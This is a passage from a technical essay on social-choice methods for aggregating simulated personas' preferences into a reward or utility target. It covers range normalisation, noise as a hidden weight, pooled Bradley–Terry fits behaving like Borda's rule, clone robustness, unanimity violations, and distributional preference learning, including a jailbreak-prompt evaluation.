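| Sum | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 | Z, Y, X |
| Sum, counting from each persona's worst outcome | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.27 | Y, X, Z |
| Rank | 0.525 | 0.625 | 0.35 | Y, X, Z |

Range normalisation moves the target from the high tax to the low one. The gap between best and worst is 100 points for Group 2, 25 for Group 1 and 15 for Group 3. Dividing each group's scores by its gap makes one of Group 3's original points count nearly seven times as much as one of Group 2's. Group 2's weight in Harsanyi's theorem falls from 35% to about 10%.

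The high tax still wins under sum normalisation, but only because the three groups' totals happen to be similar, at 120, 130 and 125. If we first measure each persona's utilities from its own worst outcome, the totals become 45, 130 and 20, and the low tax wins. Sum normalisation therefore needs a meaningful zero, which fitted utilities don't have. Some fitted utilities are usually negative, so a persona's total may be close to zero, and dividing by it then gives meaningless results.

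### The argument for range normalisation

*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives range normalisation from axioms. Relative utilitarianism scales everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 and then adds them. Working with preferences over lotteries, Dhillon and Mertens weaken Arrow's conditions and prove that this is the only rule that satisfies the weakened set. Their main change is to drop the part of Arrow's independence condition that stops the collective order of two outcomes from depending on how strongly people prefer one to the other. An earlier paper, *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon, 1995), reaches the same rule from three conditions: anonymity, a weak form of independence, and an extended Pareto condition. The extended Pareto condition requires that if two separate groups each prefer one lottery to another, the combined group does too.

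Independence is relaxed because a choice between two outcomes can't reveal how much is at stake in it. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) illustrates this with an example from an earlier paper. Four of five kindergarten children prefer x, which gives them 1,001 toys each, to y, which gives them 1,000. The fifth prefers y because it is the only cure for their fatal illness. The five choices between x and y don't reveal this difference in stakes, but choices involving other outcomes would. If the list also includes outcomes in which one of the other four dies, these children's preferences over lotteries show that the extra toy is worth almost nothing to them compared with staying alive.

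Peitler and Schlag derive range normalisation from axioms that are easier to interpret than those of Dhillon and Mertens. They require the collective to satisfy the expected-utility axioms and strict Pareto, and to treat personas anonymously. Dropping outcomes from the menu must not change how the collective ranks the rest. Preferences about outcomes off the menu may matter unless those outcomes are "comparable", meaning that every persona rates them between its best and worst outcomes on the menu.

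Harsanyi's theorem implies a weighted sum, so the proof only has to find the weights. Suppose each persona has one outcome that it rates best and everyone else rates worst. Swapping two personas' preferences and then swapping the names of their favourite outcomes restores the original situation, so the collective must be indifferent between those outcomes. On 0–1 scales, the total for each of them is the weight of the persona that likes it, so all the weights must be equal. Adding or removing comparable outcomes doesn't change the ranking, so the equal weights also apply to ordinary lists of outcomes.

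Peitler and Schlag's argument assumes at least 2n + 4 possible outcomes for n personas, and they prove that with fewer than 2n + 1, other rules also satisfy the axioms. A panel of 100 therefore needs 204 outcomes, many more than the three tax policies. If the 373 outcomes in the experiment by Mazeika and colleagues are treated as all the possible outcomes, range normalisation is no longer the only rule that satisfies the axioms once the panel has 187 members.

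### What range normalisation costs

Suppose the developers add a nuclear war to the list of outcomes, and every persona gives it −100 on the original scale. Nobody prefers it to any other outcome, but it changes every persona's range. The normalised averages become 0.81 for no tax, 0.86 for the low tax and 0.91 for the high tax, so the target moves back to Z. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) describes this sensitivity to adding or deleting dominated alternatives (outcomes that everyone likes less than some other outcome) and credits Arrow with noting it in 1951.

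An outcome that only one group finds terrible reduces only that group's influence on the other questions. Suppose the fourth outcome is instead a ban on petrol cars, which Group 1 rates at −450 and the others rate within their existing ranges. Group 1's range grows from 25 points to 500, so its views on the carbon tax count a twentieth as much as before. The low tax's lead over the high tax shrinks from 0.325 to 0.021. Whoever writes the list can therefore reduce a group's influence on one question by adding one that the group cares about more.

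Peitler and Schlag offer two versions of the rule that limit a planner's freedom to choose the outcomes used for normalising utilities. One normalises over the outcomes currently available, and the other over every outcome possible in the setting. They criticise a related approach that leaves this reference set open, because a planner could then justify nearly any decision by choosing a suitable set. In utility control, the developers write the list of outcomes, so either version still leaves them some of that freedom unless they fix the list before they see the panel's answers.

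Range normalisation also depends on the two outcomes whose utilities are hardest to estimate. A persona's best outcome wins almost all its comparisons and its worst loses almost all of them, so both fitted utilities are imprecise, and an error in either rescales all the utilities between them. Variance normalisation is less sensitive to these errors because it uses every outcome.

A more basic objection is that normalisation may remove real differences in how much personas care. Group 3 hardly cares about the tax and Group 2 cares intensely, but after normalisation a persona from either group has the same total influence. If the original points were comparable, normalisation has discarded the information that mean utility was supposed to use.

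Whether this counts as a loss depends on what the original unit measured. In an example from Peitler and Schlag, it measured money. A firm that can charge different prices charges students $20 and adults $35, while a firm that can't charges everyone $30. The single price lowers the students' benefit from buying, net of what they pay, from $10,000 to $2,500 and raises the adults' from $61,250 to $80,000, so it gives the higher dollar total. If we instead divide each group's benefit by the most it could get from any price, students fall from 0.25 to 0.06 and adults rise from 0.25 to 0.33. With equal numbers in each group, the separate prices then give the higher total. Adults count for more in the dollar total because they spend more, which is a poor reason to give them more influence.

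Aziz suggests a use of normalisation that doesn't require comparing utilities between people. If an outcome achieves 90% of the highest possible normalised total, then no other outcome can raise every persona's utility by more than about 11%, whatever unit each persona uses. This guarantee is too weak to help with contested policies. Each of the three tax outcomes is some group's favourite, so no alternative improves on any of them for everyone.

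### Does a shared rating scale solve the problem?

A developer could instead ask every persona to rate each outcome from 0 to 100. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, argue that a shared scale doesn't make raters' scores comparable. One rater may keep to scores between 0 and 10 while another keeps to scores between 90 and 100. They study people who score computer-generated text, but the argument applies to any ratings.

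If one rater's scores are consistently higher than another's, this does no harm when both score every outcome, since it adds the same amount to every average. It matters when different raters score different outcomes, as they would if a developer drew new personas for every question. A difference in spread matters in both cases, because a rater who uses the whole scale from 0 to 100 has five times the influence of one who stays between 40 and 60.

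Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a result by Craig Boutilier that gives a sufficient condition for averaging utilities. All raters must agree on which outcome is best and which is worst, and must give those two outcomes the same utilities. When people judge machine translations, including one correct and one wrong reference translation might meet this condition. The carbon tax panel fails it because each group has a different favourite. Adding a nuclear war and an end to all disease to the list of outcomes might give every persona the same worst and best outcomes. The developer would still be assuming that a war is equally bad for everyone, and the personas' answers can't test that.

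Z-scoring isn't a reliable fix either. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that ratings may not be normally distributed. On a scale of a few points, a rater may also see a bigger step from 1 to 2 than from 2 to 3, and z-scoring doesn't correct that.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose asking people for probabilities. Ninety crowdworkers read stories by four sizes of GPT-3, an early large language model, and by people. They rated each story on a five-point scale and estimated the percentage chance that one source was a better writer than another. Earlier research led the experimenters to expect five results. The ratings reproduced two of them, and the probabilities reproduced all five. Each worker judged all the sources, so the ratings' poor performance can't be explained by some workers giving higher ratings overall than others. The experiment is therefore better evidence against five-point ratings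 than for the claim that probabilities are comparable between people. Probabilities are easy to average because they all lie between 0 and 1, but, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge, they don't measure how large a preference is.

### Noise as a hidden weight

Utilities fitted to choices seem to avoid the problem, because the random utility model sets the noise to 1 for every persona. In fact this gives each persona its own unit. Suppose a persona's real utility gap between two outcomes is v, in some unit that we could compare across personas, and its choices have noise of size τ. Bradley and Terry's formula then becomes

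$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v/\tau}}$$

and a fit that assumes noise of 1 returns v/τ instead of v. Averaging the fitted utilities therefore gives each persona a weight of 1/τ, so consistent personas count for more.

Suppose three personas each choose the high tax over the low tax 73% of the time, and a fourth chooses the low tax 99% of the time. The fitted utility gaps are 1 in favour of the high tax for each of the first three and 4.6 in favour of the low tax for the fourth, so the average utility favours the low tax. Averaging the choice probabilities instead gives the high tax 55%. The fourth persona may care more about the tax or may just answer more predictably, and these choices are consistent with either explanation.

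Developers usually regularise the fit, which means adding a penalty for large utilities, because a persona that always gives the same answer has no finite fitted utilities. If the penalty is half the square of the gap between the two options' utilities, a persona that chooses the high tax ten times out of ten gets a gap of 1.63. If it chooses the high tax a hundred times out of a hundred, it gets 3.36. Its influence on the average therefore depends on the strength of the penalty and the number of questions, which are unrelated to its preferences.

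Sampling temperature affects the weights in the same way. A language model scores each possible answer, then divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. When there are two possible answers, the probabilities follow the formula above with the temperature in place of τ, so halving the temperature doubles every fitted utility. If the model's scores for two outcomes differ by 1, it chooses the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and every time at 0.

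If all personas use the same temperature, it scales their utilities equally and the collective order stays the same. If they don't, the differences in temperature can change the result. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the panel's fitted utilities are proportional to the original table, so that the high tax wins. Lowering only Group 1's temperature to 0.3 makes the low tax win, and lowering it to 0.1 makes no tax win. Few developers would do this on purpose, but it could happen if different language models played different groups, since models differ in how sharply they score their answers. A profile that makes the simulating model more certain has the same effect as a lower temperature. If the model gives nearly the same answer every time it plays a committed partisan but varies its answers when it plays a moderate, the fitted average will overweight partisans.

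Range and variance normalisation remove this weight, because a lower temperature stretches all of a persona's utility gaps by the same factor. At a temperature of 0, however, the choices contain only the persona's ranking, so neither method can recover the sizes of the gaps. With the penalty described above, range normalisation then gives the middle of three outcomes 0.5 wherever it really stood, as rank normalisation would.

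### Could noise be the right unit?

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed that the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice should count equally for everyone, which gives more weight to people who notice finer differences. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016) revives the idea using just-noticeable differences, the smallest differences that a person detects with some set probability, commonly 75%. Under Bradley and Terry's formula, a persona picks the better of two outcomes 75% of the time when their fitted utilities differ by about 1.1. Averaging fitted utilities across personas is therefore close to counting noticeable steps, as Edgeworth suggested.

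Argenziano and Gilboa support the proposal with a theorem. Its main condition is that when two options differ for only one person, society prefers one to the other exactly when that person does. Society therefore can't be more or less sensitive than the person affected, so raising anyone's utility by one noticeable step raises society's utility by one of its own steps. Everyone's steps must then count equally, which means weighting each person by the inverse of their just-noticeable difference. Like Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof of Harsanyi's theorem, this theorem assumes that one person's share can change while everyone else's stays fixed, so it doesn't cover a national tax.

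Argenziano and Gilboa give an example with some appeal, in which two colleagues want the only parking space next to their building and one of them uses a wheelchair. Having to climb two stairs would make a noticeable difference to the colleague who uses the wheelchair but not to the one who can walk. They also give a counterexample involving two bottles of wine, one excellent and one ordinary. A connoisseur notices many steps in quality between them and a novice notices few, so the rule awards the better bottle to the connoisseur, who has probably already had more good wine. Argenziano and Gilboa still find the rule ethically appealing. They reply that it applies to a single period, and that over several periods the novice might have the better claim, because good wine could refine the novice's taste.

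The case is much weaker for personas. Argenziano and Gilboa observe that people would find it hard to cheat under this rule, because pretending to be less sensitive lowers their weight and they can't show more sensitivity than they have. But a developer can make a persona perfectly sensitive by setting the temperature to 0. The noise in a persona's answers comes from the simulating model and its settings, so it doesn't measure how finely the represented citizen perceives differences.

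A similar weight also turns up when several models train alongside one another. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, studies agents that each train a model on their own reward, while a penalty keeps the model's answers close to those of the agents it observes. The penalty's strength, β, is also called a temperature, although it has nothing to do with how the model samples words. If each agent judges its answers against a fixed outside standard, all of them converge on the response y with the highest value of

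$$\sum_v \frac{\pi_v}{\beta_v}\, r_v(y)$$

where r_v is agent v's reward and π_v is its influence, meaning its long-run share of the network's attention. In every round an agent adds its reward divided by β to the logarithm of its answer probabilities, and the agents that observe it average those logarithms. Lowering β therefore raises an agent's weight, and so does multiplying its rewards by a constant, which the other agents can't detect because they never see its reward model.

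In one of Vojnović's examples, a central agent has a quarter of the influence and gives one response a reward of 6, while two others share the rest and give a rival response a reward of 1. With equal temperatures, the weighted totals are 1.5 and 0.75, so the central agent's preferred response wins. If the agents instead judge answers against one another's current behaviour, only the comparison probabilities matter. A preference, however strong, then counts for at most a win probability of 1, and the rival response wins.

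Vojnović also tested the weights on three copies of a small language model, each trained towards a different quality that human raters had scored. One copy had the least influence but a temperature a quarter as high as the others', which gave it the largest weight. On 220 prompts where the weighted and unweighted sums favoured different responses, the copies collectively favoured the response with the higher weighted sum 94% of the time after 25 rounds. The copies chose between two fixed responses per prompt and did not write their own, so the test confirms the arithmetic in a simple setting. The same arithmetic would apply to a simulated panel if a developer trained one model per group and let the models influence one another. A single network trained on pooled votes, as in the simulated assembly, has no such weights.

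### Rules that need no common scale

Some rules, such as choosing by the direction of the median gain, give the same result whatever zero and unit each persona uses. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey recommend reporting a policy's median gain alongside its mean gain, partly because evaluations based on the median don't require comparing utilities between people. On the carbon tax panel, the median persona loses 15 points when the high tax replaces the low one, so the low tax wins. Rescaling can change the size of this loss but not its direction, which depends only on whether more than half the panel gains or loses. This rule is therefore the same as pairwise majority.

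Alamdari and colleagues develop such rules for AI systems that act step by step in an environment. They describe each policy by how often it would take each action in each situation, which makes it a point in a geometric shape containing all possible policies. A policy's rank for one person is the share of the shape's volume made up of policies that the person likes less. Rescaling that person's rewards or adding a constant to them leaves this share unchanged. Borda's rule adds up the shares across people, but they show that finding the winning policy is computationally hard. In their experiments they found quantile fairness especially appealing. This rule looks for a policy that ranks as high as possible for the person who ranks it lowest. For a short list of outcomes, the equivalent of the volume share is the number of other outcomes that a persona ranks lower. Under quantile fairness,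 the low tax wins on the panel because it is the only outcome that no group ranks last.

They also adapt the proportional veto core, an older idea in which any x% of the voters can veto x% of the alternatives. On the panel, Group 2 has 35% of the votes, enough to veto one of the three outcomes, and it vetoes having no tax. Groups 1 and 3 together have 65% and veto the high tax. This leaves the low tax, and no rescaling of the groups' utilities can change that result.

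The result of a veto rule still depends on how many outcomes are listed, though not on how extreme they are. If the developers list four slightly different versions of the high tax, there are six outcomes, and Group 2 prefers four of them to the low tax. With 35% of the votes, it can now veto the low tax. Groups 1 and 3 no longer have enough votes to veto every version of the high tax, so the version they dislike least survives. Alamdari and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the volume of all possible policies, but a list of sentences about the world has no such volume, so the developers decide how many versions of each policy to include.

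## Is one fit to everyone's choices the same as the average of separate fits?

The mean-utility rule needs utilities for every persona. A developer can fit a utility model to each persona's choices and average the results, or do much less work by fitting one model to all the choices pooled together. Reward models for chatbots usually come from a pooled fit. The standard formula for that fit, given in the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), does not identify who made each comparison.

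The two approaches can favour different outcomes. Suppose 70% of a panel favours outcome A over outcome B by 1 unit of Bradley–Terry utility (one log-odds unit), and the other 30% favours B by 4 units. The average of the separate utilities favours B by half a unit:

$$0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 4 = -0.5$$

To find the pooled share, write S(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) for the logistic curve that turns a utility gap into a choice probability. The share of choices that go to A is then

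$$0.7\,S(1) + 0.3\,S(-4) = 0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.018 = 0.517$$

A pooled fit has only this 51.7% to reproduce, so it puts A ahead by log(0.517/0.483), or 0.07.

The answers differ because the logistic curve flattens out. The 30% already choose B 98% of the time, so doubling their preference to 8 units hardly changes their choices. The average gap in favour of B grows from 0.5 to 1.7, but A's share of the choices falls only to 51.2%. Aouad and colleagues show that the effect has no limit. Once about 68.4% of the panel favours A by 1 unit, the pooled fit puts A first however strongly everyone else prefers B.

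They also derive the weight a pooled fit gives each persona when utility is a weighted sum of an outcome's features and the feature differences between compared outcomes are normally distributed. A persona's weight is the average variance of its choices, p(1 − p), where p is the probability that it picks a given side. That variance is 0.197 for a persona that picks its favourite 73% of the time and 0.018 for one that picks it 98% of the time, an elevenfold difference.

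Averaging separate fits has the opposite bias, because it gives more weight to personas who choose consistently. If the 30% really have four times as much at stake, the pooled fit ignores how strongly they feel. If the simulating model only makes their choices more predictable, the pooled fit is safer.

Further training can magnify even a lead of 0.07. Halpern and colleagues note that optimising a language model against a reward model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly the training favours higher reward. If A and B start out equally likely, the model picks A 52% of the time at β = 1 and 97% at β = 50.

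Even with more votes of the same kind, no method can always recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning*. In their example, half of one panel values B 3 points more than A and the other half values it 1 point less, so B is better by 1 point on average. In another panel, half the members value B 1 point more than A and half value it 3 points less, so B is worse by 1 point on average. If everyone always chooses the option they prefer, both panels split 50–50.

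### What a pooled fit ranks by

If the pooled fit does not estimate average utility, it must be doing something else, and in the simplest case the answer is Borda's rule. Suppose the fit can give each of m outcomes any score it likes, and the panel has compared every pair equally often. Let p(a, b) be the share that prefers a to b. Setting the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss to zero for the score u(a) gives

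$$\sum_{b \ne a} S\big(u(a) - u(b)\big) = \sum_{b \ne a} p(a,b)$$

The right-hand side is m − 1 times a's Borda score, and the left-hand side is the model's prediction of that total. The predictions for individual pairs may be wrong, but the fit must match each outcome's overall win rate.

The ranking follows in one more step. Define

$$F(t) = \sum_{b} S\big(t - u(b)\big)$$

with the sum running over all the outcomes, including a itself, which adds S(0) = 1/2. Then F(u(a)) equals 1/2 plus m − 1 times a's Borda score. Since F rises with t and is the same function for every outcome, a higher Borda score always goes with a higher fitted utility. A penalty on large utilities, which developers often add, contributes a term to F that also rises with t, so the order survives it. Halpern and colleagues, whose proof this follows, trace the win-rate identity back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

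On the carbon tax panel, the fit assigns utilities of 0.28 to the low tax (Y), 0 to no tax (X) and −0.48 to the high tax (Z). It predicts that 57% prefer Y to X, when 60% of the panel did, and that 68% prefer Y to Z, when 65% did. The two errors cancel, so Y's overall win rate is exactly right. The high tax had the highest mean utility on this panel, so pooling the votes moves the target from the high tax to the low one without anyone having to decide on that change.

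Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled order matches the order of average utilities if each persona's utility for an outcome is the average plus random noise, drawn independently for each outcome from the same well-behaved distribution. Political opinions rarely meet this condition, because someone who values a high tax far more than the average citizen does probably values having no tax far less.

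The pooled fit can rank outcomes differently from the averages even when every majority agrees with the averages. In another of their examples, 60% of people value outcome P at 10 and the rest value it at 0; 90% value Q at 3 and the rest at 1; and everyone values R at 2. P has the highest average, 6, compared with 2.8 for Q and 2 for R, and it beats each of them by 60 to 40. But Q beats R by 90 to 10, which gives Q a Borda score of 0.65 to P's 0.60, so the pooled fit ranks Q first.

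Borda's rule replaces each person's utility for an outcome with its percentile among all the outcomes, so very strong feelings count for less. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students, who badly need the information. Pooled training would teach the chatbot to leave the grants out. They also point out that a rule that follows the most extreme preferences could be worse.

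### Rounding the shares to majorities

Suppose the developer replaces each share with a label for the majority's side, so that p(a, b) becomes 1 or 0. The sum on the right-hand side is then the number of majority contests that a wins, which is its Copeland score, and the rest of the proof goes through as before. (The fit needs the penalty here, because an outcome that wins every contest would otherwise get an infinite score.)

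Rounding can change the winner. Let 51 personas rank X, Y, Z and 49 rank Y, Z, X.

| Outcome | Borda score (fit to shares) | Majority contests won (fit to majority labels) |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.51 | 2 |
| Y | 0.745 | 1 |
| Z | 0.245 | 0 |

The target fitted to shares ranks Y first, since nobody ranks Y below second. The target fitted to majority labels ranks X first, although 49 of the 100 personas rank X last. If two personas moved from the larger group to the smaller one, X would drop from first to last under majority labels, but the order under shares would stay Y, X, Z.

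Rounding would have had a less clear-cut effect in the simulated assembly of Mazeika and colleagues, because the majority among six personas is often wrong. Labels taken from such small votes would behave like exaggerated vote shares, so the resulting order would lie somewhere between Borda's and Copeland's.

### A variance for every outcome

Mazeika and colleagues measured utilities with a Thurstone model that gives each outcome its own variance, and the Borda result does not automatically carry over to it. The proof relies on the logistic curve, under which each comparison contributes exactly the predicted share minus the observed share to the derivative. Under a Gaussian curve, that difference is multiplied by a weight that varies from pair to pair. With separate variances, the model can also match the votes more flexibly.

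The panel of 51 and 49 shows how much this can matter. One possible fit gives X a mean of 26 and a standard deviation of 1,000, Y a mean of 1 and Z a mean of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for both Y and Z. Thurstone's formula then predicts 51% for X over Y, 51% for X over Z and practically 100% for Y over Z, which match the panel's shares. Any fit this close must give X the highest mean, because the formula predicts a share above one half only for the option with the higher mean. The fit represents the panel's split over X as a very large variance.

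This makes it hard to say what an edited model prefers. The network learns a letter probability for each pair, and it can learn 51%, 51% and 100% without contradiction. We get an order only by fitting utilities to its choices. On these votes, a Bradley–Terry fit would rank Y first, and a Thurstone fit with separate variances would rank X first. With 373 outcomes, Thurstone's model could not match every share, and its order could differ from Borda's or Copeland's.

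### Reworded outcomes and the choice of questions

Borda scores depend on an outcome's rivals, so adding duplicates to the list can change the ranking from a pooled fit. Suppose the developers add two rewordings of Q to the earlier list of P, Q and R, and every persona regards them as equivalent to the original. P still wins 60% of its comparisons. Half of each Q version's comparisons are now against the other two versions, and it wins half of those, so its win rate falls from 65% to 57.5%. P moves into first place even though no persona's preferences have changed.

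*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the standard fit, with its penalty on large scores, is sensitive to near-duplicates in general, and proposes a weighted version that is not. The method represents each option as a point in space and weights it by the fraction of the space that lies closer to it than to any other option, so options in a crowded region get small weights. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two options' weights. In the example, the three versions of Q would share the weight of one outcome, and Q would come first again. In an experiment with neural networks, near-duplicates changed the standard fit's output significantly more than the weighted fit's.

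Halpern and colleagues observe that this guarantee holds only relative to a chosen measure of distance. It also assumes that preferences change gradually as options move apart. Both assumptions seem reasonable for chatbot answers, which often paraphrase one another, but less so for one-sentence descriptions of the world. A sentence about adopting a carbon tax shares most of its words with one about repealing it, and a distance measure that placed them close together would treat opposite policies as nearly the same.

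The choice of questions has a similar effect. The proof of the Borda result assumed that the panel compares every pair equally often. Suppose 100 personas compare P with Q, but fewer compare each of them with R. If at least 67 do, the fit puts Q first, as before. If fewer do, P comes first, because P's direct victory over Q outweighs Q's success against R. This matters in practice because Mazeika and colleagues asked their panel about only 18% of the possible pairs. Their method for measuring utilities also concentrates its questions on outcomes with similar scores. A developer who chose the panel's questions that way would change the aggregation rule as well as save money.

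### How a fit can reverse a unanimous preference

So far each outcome has had its own score. Real reward models compute scores from shared parameters, so they can score answers that nobody has rated. In the simplest version, a language model turns each answer into a list of numerical features, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features, with the same weights for every answer.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that such a model can rank one option above a second even when every voter prefers the second. Every standard voting rule avoids this. Their proof uses three options and a near-copy of each. The table shows a numerical example of their construction, in which 75% of voters score options by feature 1 plus four times feature 2, and 25% score them by minus feature 1.

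| Option | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Score from the 75% | Score from the 25% | Pooled fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 1.51 |
| K′ | 1.9 | 1 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 1.44 |
| L | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.80 |
| L′ | 0.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.72 |
| M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.07 |

Everybody prefers M′ to M. The larger group prefers it because it has more of feature 2, and the smaller group because it has less of feature 1. The pooled fit gives feature 1 a weight of about 0.71 and feature 2 a weight of about 0.08, so M′ scores below M.

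This result comes from the other comparisons. The panel splits 75 to 25 on K against L, on L against M and on K against M, so the pooled model fits best when it spaces the three options about evenly. K and L differ only in feature 1, so that feature accounts for the whole step between them. L and M also differ by 1 on feature 1, so an equal step between them leaves almost nothing for feature 2 to explain. The unanimous comparison has too little influence to change these weights because its options differ only slightly in their features.

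Ge and colleagues show that the problem affects every loss in a broad class that includes the ones developers normally use, so the logistic curve is not the cause. Fitting to majority labels guarantees that the model reproduces the majority's ranking whenever one exists and the features allow it. It does not guarantee that the model respects unanimous preferences, and no rule that uses only the direction of each majority can do so in this setting.

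Ge and colleagues' own rule fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it picks the option with the highest Copeland score among those that some set of weights could place there without contradicting a unanimous preference. A computer can do this in reasonable time by solving a series of small linear programs. The rule requires only the unanimous preferences and the majority preference between each pair of options. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not set out to outperform existing methods.

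Later work looks for more practical repairs. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm for these weighted-sum reward models that violates unanimity and majority rankings less often than the Bradley–Terry fit, on both artificial and real preference data. A more flexible reward model does not reliably fix the problem, since Halpern and colleagues report that the failure extends to richer classes. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat written principles such as helpfulness and low toxicity as the voters, and instead suggest designing the set of comparisons so that ordinary training respects unanimity.

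The danger is probably small for the outcomes on a developer's list. When there are more features than outcomes, a weighted sum can give every outcome whatever score it needs, unless some outcomes' features are combinations of the others'. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for several models about the size of the one Mazeika and colleagues edited, and there are only 373 outcomes. The danger is greater for outcomes that the panel never compared, because their scores come entirely from the shared parameters. The fit could reverse a preference that every persona holds about those outcomes, and a test on the listed outcomes would not detect it.

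### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest keeping the pooled data but fitting a distribution of utilities to each option instead of a single number. This is meant to account for what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who answered. Their method, distributional preference learning, has two versions. In one, the network produces a mean and a standard deviation for each option, fitted with Thurstone's formula. This is the same kind of model Mazeika and colleagues use for utilities. The other spreads probability over ten evenly spaced utility values, so it can represent a panel that splits into two camps.

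The fitted ranges indicate how much the hidden context matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues compute

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the fitted means}}{\text{variance of the fitted means} + \text{average fitted variance}}$$

A value near 1 means the options explain nearly all the variation in utility, and a low value suggests disagreement or some other hidden influence.

The first test of the method used artificial data in which each option is a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility is the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, it is either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. Average utility therefore equals the number, so 0.9 is better than 0.7 on average. But Borda scores reverse that order, with 0.5 for the option at 0.9 and 0.8 for the option at 0.7. The ordinary fit agreed closely with the Borda scores, as the theorem predicts, and the distributional fits correctly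 showed large variances from 0.8 upwards.

The main experiment used an Anthropic dataset in which human annotators had compared pairs of chatbot answers, choosing the more helpful answer in some pairs and the less harmful one in others. The prompts revealed which standard applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the human annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, as the reward model.

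The test used 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful answer. The researchers also recorded how often each reward model agreed with annotators about which answer to a harmless request was more helpful.

| Reward model | Scores the harmful answer higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
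| Ordinary fit, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary fit, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary fit, all labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, all labels | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, scored cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten utility values, all labels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten utility values, scored cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Cautious scoring judges an answer by the bottom 1% of its fitted range, so an answer that is very bad by one standard scores low even if it is good by the other. With ten utility values, cautious scoring chose the harmful answer in 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 under the ordinary fit. The mean-and-variance version chose it in 38, a reduction that could be chance. Both cautious versions lost about two points of agreement on helpfulness. Without cautious scoring, the distributional models did somewhat worse than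 the ordinary one, so the improvement came from the change in scoring rule.

The models did detect the conflict. For the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture. A developer could use this measure to find the outcomes that divide a simulated panel, even with one answer per persona. It would not show whether the personas hold firm but opposite views or are each undecided, because random answering is also a hidden context.

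Cautious scoring is itself an aggregation rule, and a strongly protective one. On the panel of 51 and 49, it penalises X for its very large variance, so the same votes give Y, Z, X under cautious scoring, Y, X, Z under the Bradley–Terry fit and X, Y, Z under Thurstone means. Giving low scores to options that divide people suits jailbreaks, where refusing does little harm, but on a carbon tax it would favour whichever policy arouses the least disagreement.

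### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues keep the single number per outcome and change the loss. Cross-entropy rewards a fit for matching the size of each share. Their sign estimator only counts how many votes the fitted order contradicts:

$$\text{loss} = -\,\text{average of } \big[\, y \times \text{sign}\big(u(a) - u(b)\big) \big]$$

where y is 1 if the persona chose a and −1 if it chose b.

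The justification assumes that for every persona whose utility gap between two outcomes exceeds the average gap by some amount, another falls short by the same amount. If the average gap is zero, the choice probabilities of each such pair add up to 1, so the panel splits 50–50. Raising the average gap in favour of one outcome raises the share choosing it. The majority therefore favours the outcome with the higher average utility, and a fit that follows majorities ranks all the outcomes the same way.

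A pooled cross-entropy fit can fail to recover users' average weights even under symmetry. In one of Aouad and colleagues' examples, half the users weight two features by 2 and −1, and the other half by 0 and 1, so the average weights are 1 and 0. Users in the first half have larger utilities and choose more consistently, so the pooled fit gives them less influence and puts a positive weight on the second feature.

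The guarantee fails without symmetry, as in the panel that opened this section. The 70% are 1.5 units to one side of the average gap and the 30% are 3.5 units to the other. A's share is above one half, so the sign estimator chooses A, as the pooled fit does, while the average favours B. Intense minorities on one side of an issue are common in politics, and in those cases the sign estimator is not guaranteed to choose the option the average favours.

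If each outcome has its own score and the panel compares all pairs equally often, the sign estimator picks the same order as Kemeny's rule, the one that contradicts the fewest votes. It is therefore also a voting rule, and it agrees with the majority on every pair whenever the majorities do not form a cycle. Ge and colleagues found that Kemeny's rule can violate unanimity when scores must be a weighted sum of features, so the sign estimator can too.

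The estimator is hard to train. Its loss changes in jumps, so gradient-based training has no slope to follow, and minimising the loss exactly is computationally intractable in general. Aouad and colleagues replace the sign function with a smooth curve that gets steeper during training. They prove that the error shrinks at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of votes, up to logarithmic factors. At that rate, halving the error takes about eight times as many votes. Previous general methods converge more slowly as the number of features grows.

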